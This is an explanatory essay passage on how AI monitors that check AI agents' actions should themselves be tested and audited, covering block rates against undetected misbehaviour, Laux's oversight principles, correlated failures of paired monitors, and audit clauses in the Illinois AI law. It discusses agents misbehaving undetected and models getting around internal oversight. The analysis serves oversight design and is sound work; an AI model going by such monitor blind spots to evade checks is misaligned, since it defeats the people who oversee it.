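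Companies do publish some figures, but often the wrong ones for this purpose. According to Mint, a monitor checks every action that Anthropic's internal agents propose, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. This is a block rate, which mixes correct blocks with false alarms:

block rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

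The published block rate depends on how often agents misbehave, how often the monitor catches them, and how often it blocks harmless actions. False alarms must be very rare, because blocks of any kind are rare, but we can't tell how much the monitor misses. A billion decisions at that rate means about 21,000 blocks. If every block was correct and the monitor catches 83% of bad actions, as Claude Code's did in testing, it missed about 4,400. If it catches only 10%, it missed about 190,000. Both are consistent with what Anthropic disclosed, so a customer who took the low block rate as proof of well-behaved agents would be guessing. Publishing the results of planted tests alongside the block rate would remove most of this uncertainty.

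### Planning for failure

An overseer's error rate can get worse, and its owner may be slow to disclose this. Laux (2023) argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that institutions should assume from the start that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He borrows the idea from democratic theory, in which elections and independent courts make it safer to trust a government because they are designed without assuming that it will behave well.

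Laux wrote his six principles for human overseers of AI, mainly in the public sector. The last column of the table extends them to AI overseers, which he does not do himself.

| Principle | For human overseers | For an AI overseer |
|---|---|---|
| **Justification** | evidence shows that they can do the job | it passes tests with planted faults before it starts work |
| **Periodical mandates** | auditors rotate, so that they don't grow too close to a client | the developer has to change its AI auditor every few years |
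| **Collective decisions** | several people decide, in case one is corrupt or mistaken | models from different companies check the same system |
| **Limited competence** | overseers check one another, and none gains too much power | a separate body audits the overseer, which can't change its own rules |
| **Accountability** | people can appeal, and overseers may be liable for negligence | a customer can ask a person to review a blocked payment, and somebody is liable for mistakes |
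| **Transparency** | the public learns how oversight works and how well | the bank discloses the monitor, its rules and its error rates |

Not all of these apply equally well to AI auditors. Laux admits that rotation may keep human auditors from gaining the experience they need. An AI auditor doesn't need years on the job, but each replacement's error rates are unknown until somebody tests it, so frequent rotation has a drawback for AI auditors too.

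A second AI monitor adds much protection only if it fails in different ways from the first. If two monitors each miss 17% of bad actions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same action only 0.17², or about 2.9%, of the time. A jury gives some protection against a corrupt juror because the jurors are different people, but two copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, and the pair might miss nearly 17%. A bank that uses two monitors to check payments would have to test whether they fail in different ways, since even models from different companies may share weaknesses. It would also annoy more customers, because either monitor could block a legitimate payment.

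Accountability requires a person, because nobody can fine or dismiss a model. That person can't check every verdict. Anthropic's second monitor, which reads transcripts after agents have acted, flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and humans receive about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. But a named person can be held responsible for the choice of overseer, the planted tests and the decision about which cases reach a human. Unlike the monitor, that person then has a reason to care about the detection rate. Naming someone without giving them authority would only create misplaced trust, which Laux warns is a risk of human oversight that doesn't work.

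Independence from the maker of the monitored system matters for all six principles, because a company that controls the overseer also controls the tests and what the public hears about them. The public's preference for outside audits is therefore sensible, whatever its reasons. But the overseer must also be capable, because an outside organization acting in good faith will still produce useless reports if its overseer is useless.

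### What the law requires

So far, the law does little to create these conditions. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Illinois has the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit. California and New York also regulate advanced AI but do not require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Another law firm, Cooley (2026), thinks the Illinois law may mark a new phase of regulation in which governments demand verification as well as disclosure.

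The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of the most advanced models with annual revenues above $500 million to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to the materials it reasonably needs, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

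The audit clause neither allows nor forbids AI auditors. An AI system probably could not be the auditor in its own right, because the clause is written for organisations with staff. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting experts, and the report must list the personnel involved and carry the lead auditor's signature. But the clause does not stop an audit firm from giving most of the work to an AI auditor, as METR did with the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in. The firm would presumably have to disclose this, because the report must describe the methods used.

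The rules on conflicts of interest cover the firm and its personnel but don't mention its software. A firm could apparently audit Anthropic with Claude, or OpenAI with a GPT model, and still count as independent. The audit report also doesn't have to include the AI auditor's error rates, so readers couldn't judge how much to trust a report that found no problems.

Human interests get more attention, but gaps remain there too. Raji and colleagues list independent selection and pay among the things that make audits effective, but in Illinois the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The clause doesn't limit how many years the developer may keep the same one. An auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be agreeable even if no single fee depends on its findings, and Laux recommends rotation to address this problem. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Davis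 Wright Tremaine puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the larger amount is 0.6% of the revenue at which the audit duty begins.

The law would not help the bank customer with her blocked payment. It deals with catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and it creates no duty to audit a bank's monitor. It may cover the monitors that developers use on their own agents, because a safety framework has to address the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company. Even then, the auditor would mainly check whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, and a developer could pass that check with a weak framework.

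The drafts of the EU's AI Act that Laux examined in 2023 required that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, but did not specify how far AI could help them. Laux thinks some help may be necessary because the systems are too complex for people to audit alone, and he wants overseers to disclose that help.

According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and supervise the organisations that audit large AI developers. A licensing body could ask those organisations how many planted faults their AI auditors miss, and refuse to license any that didn't know.
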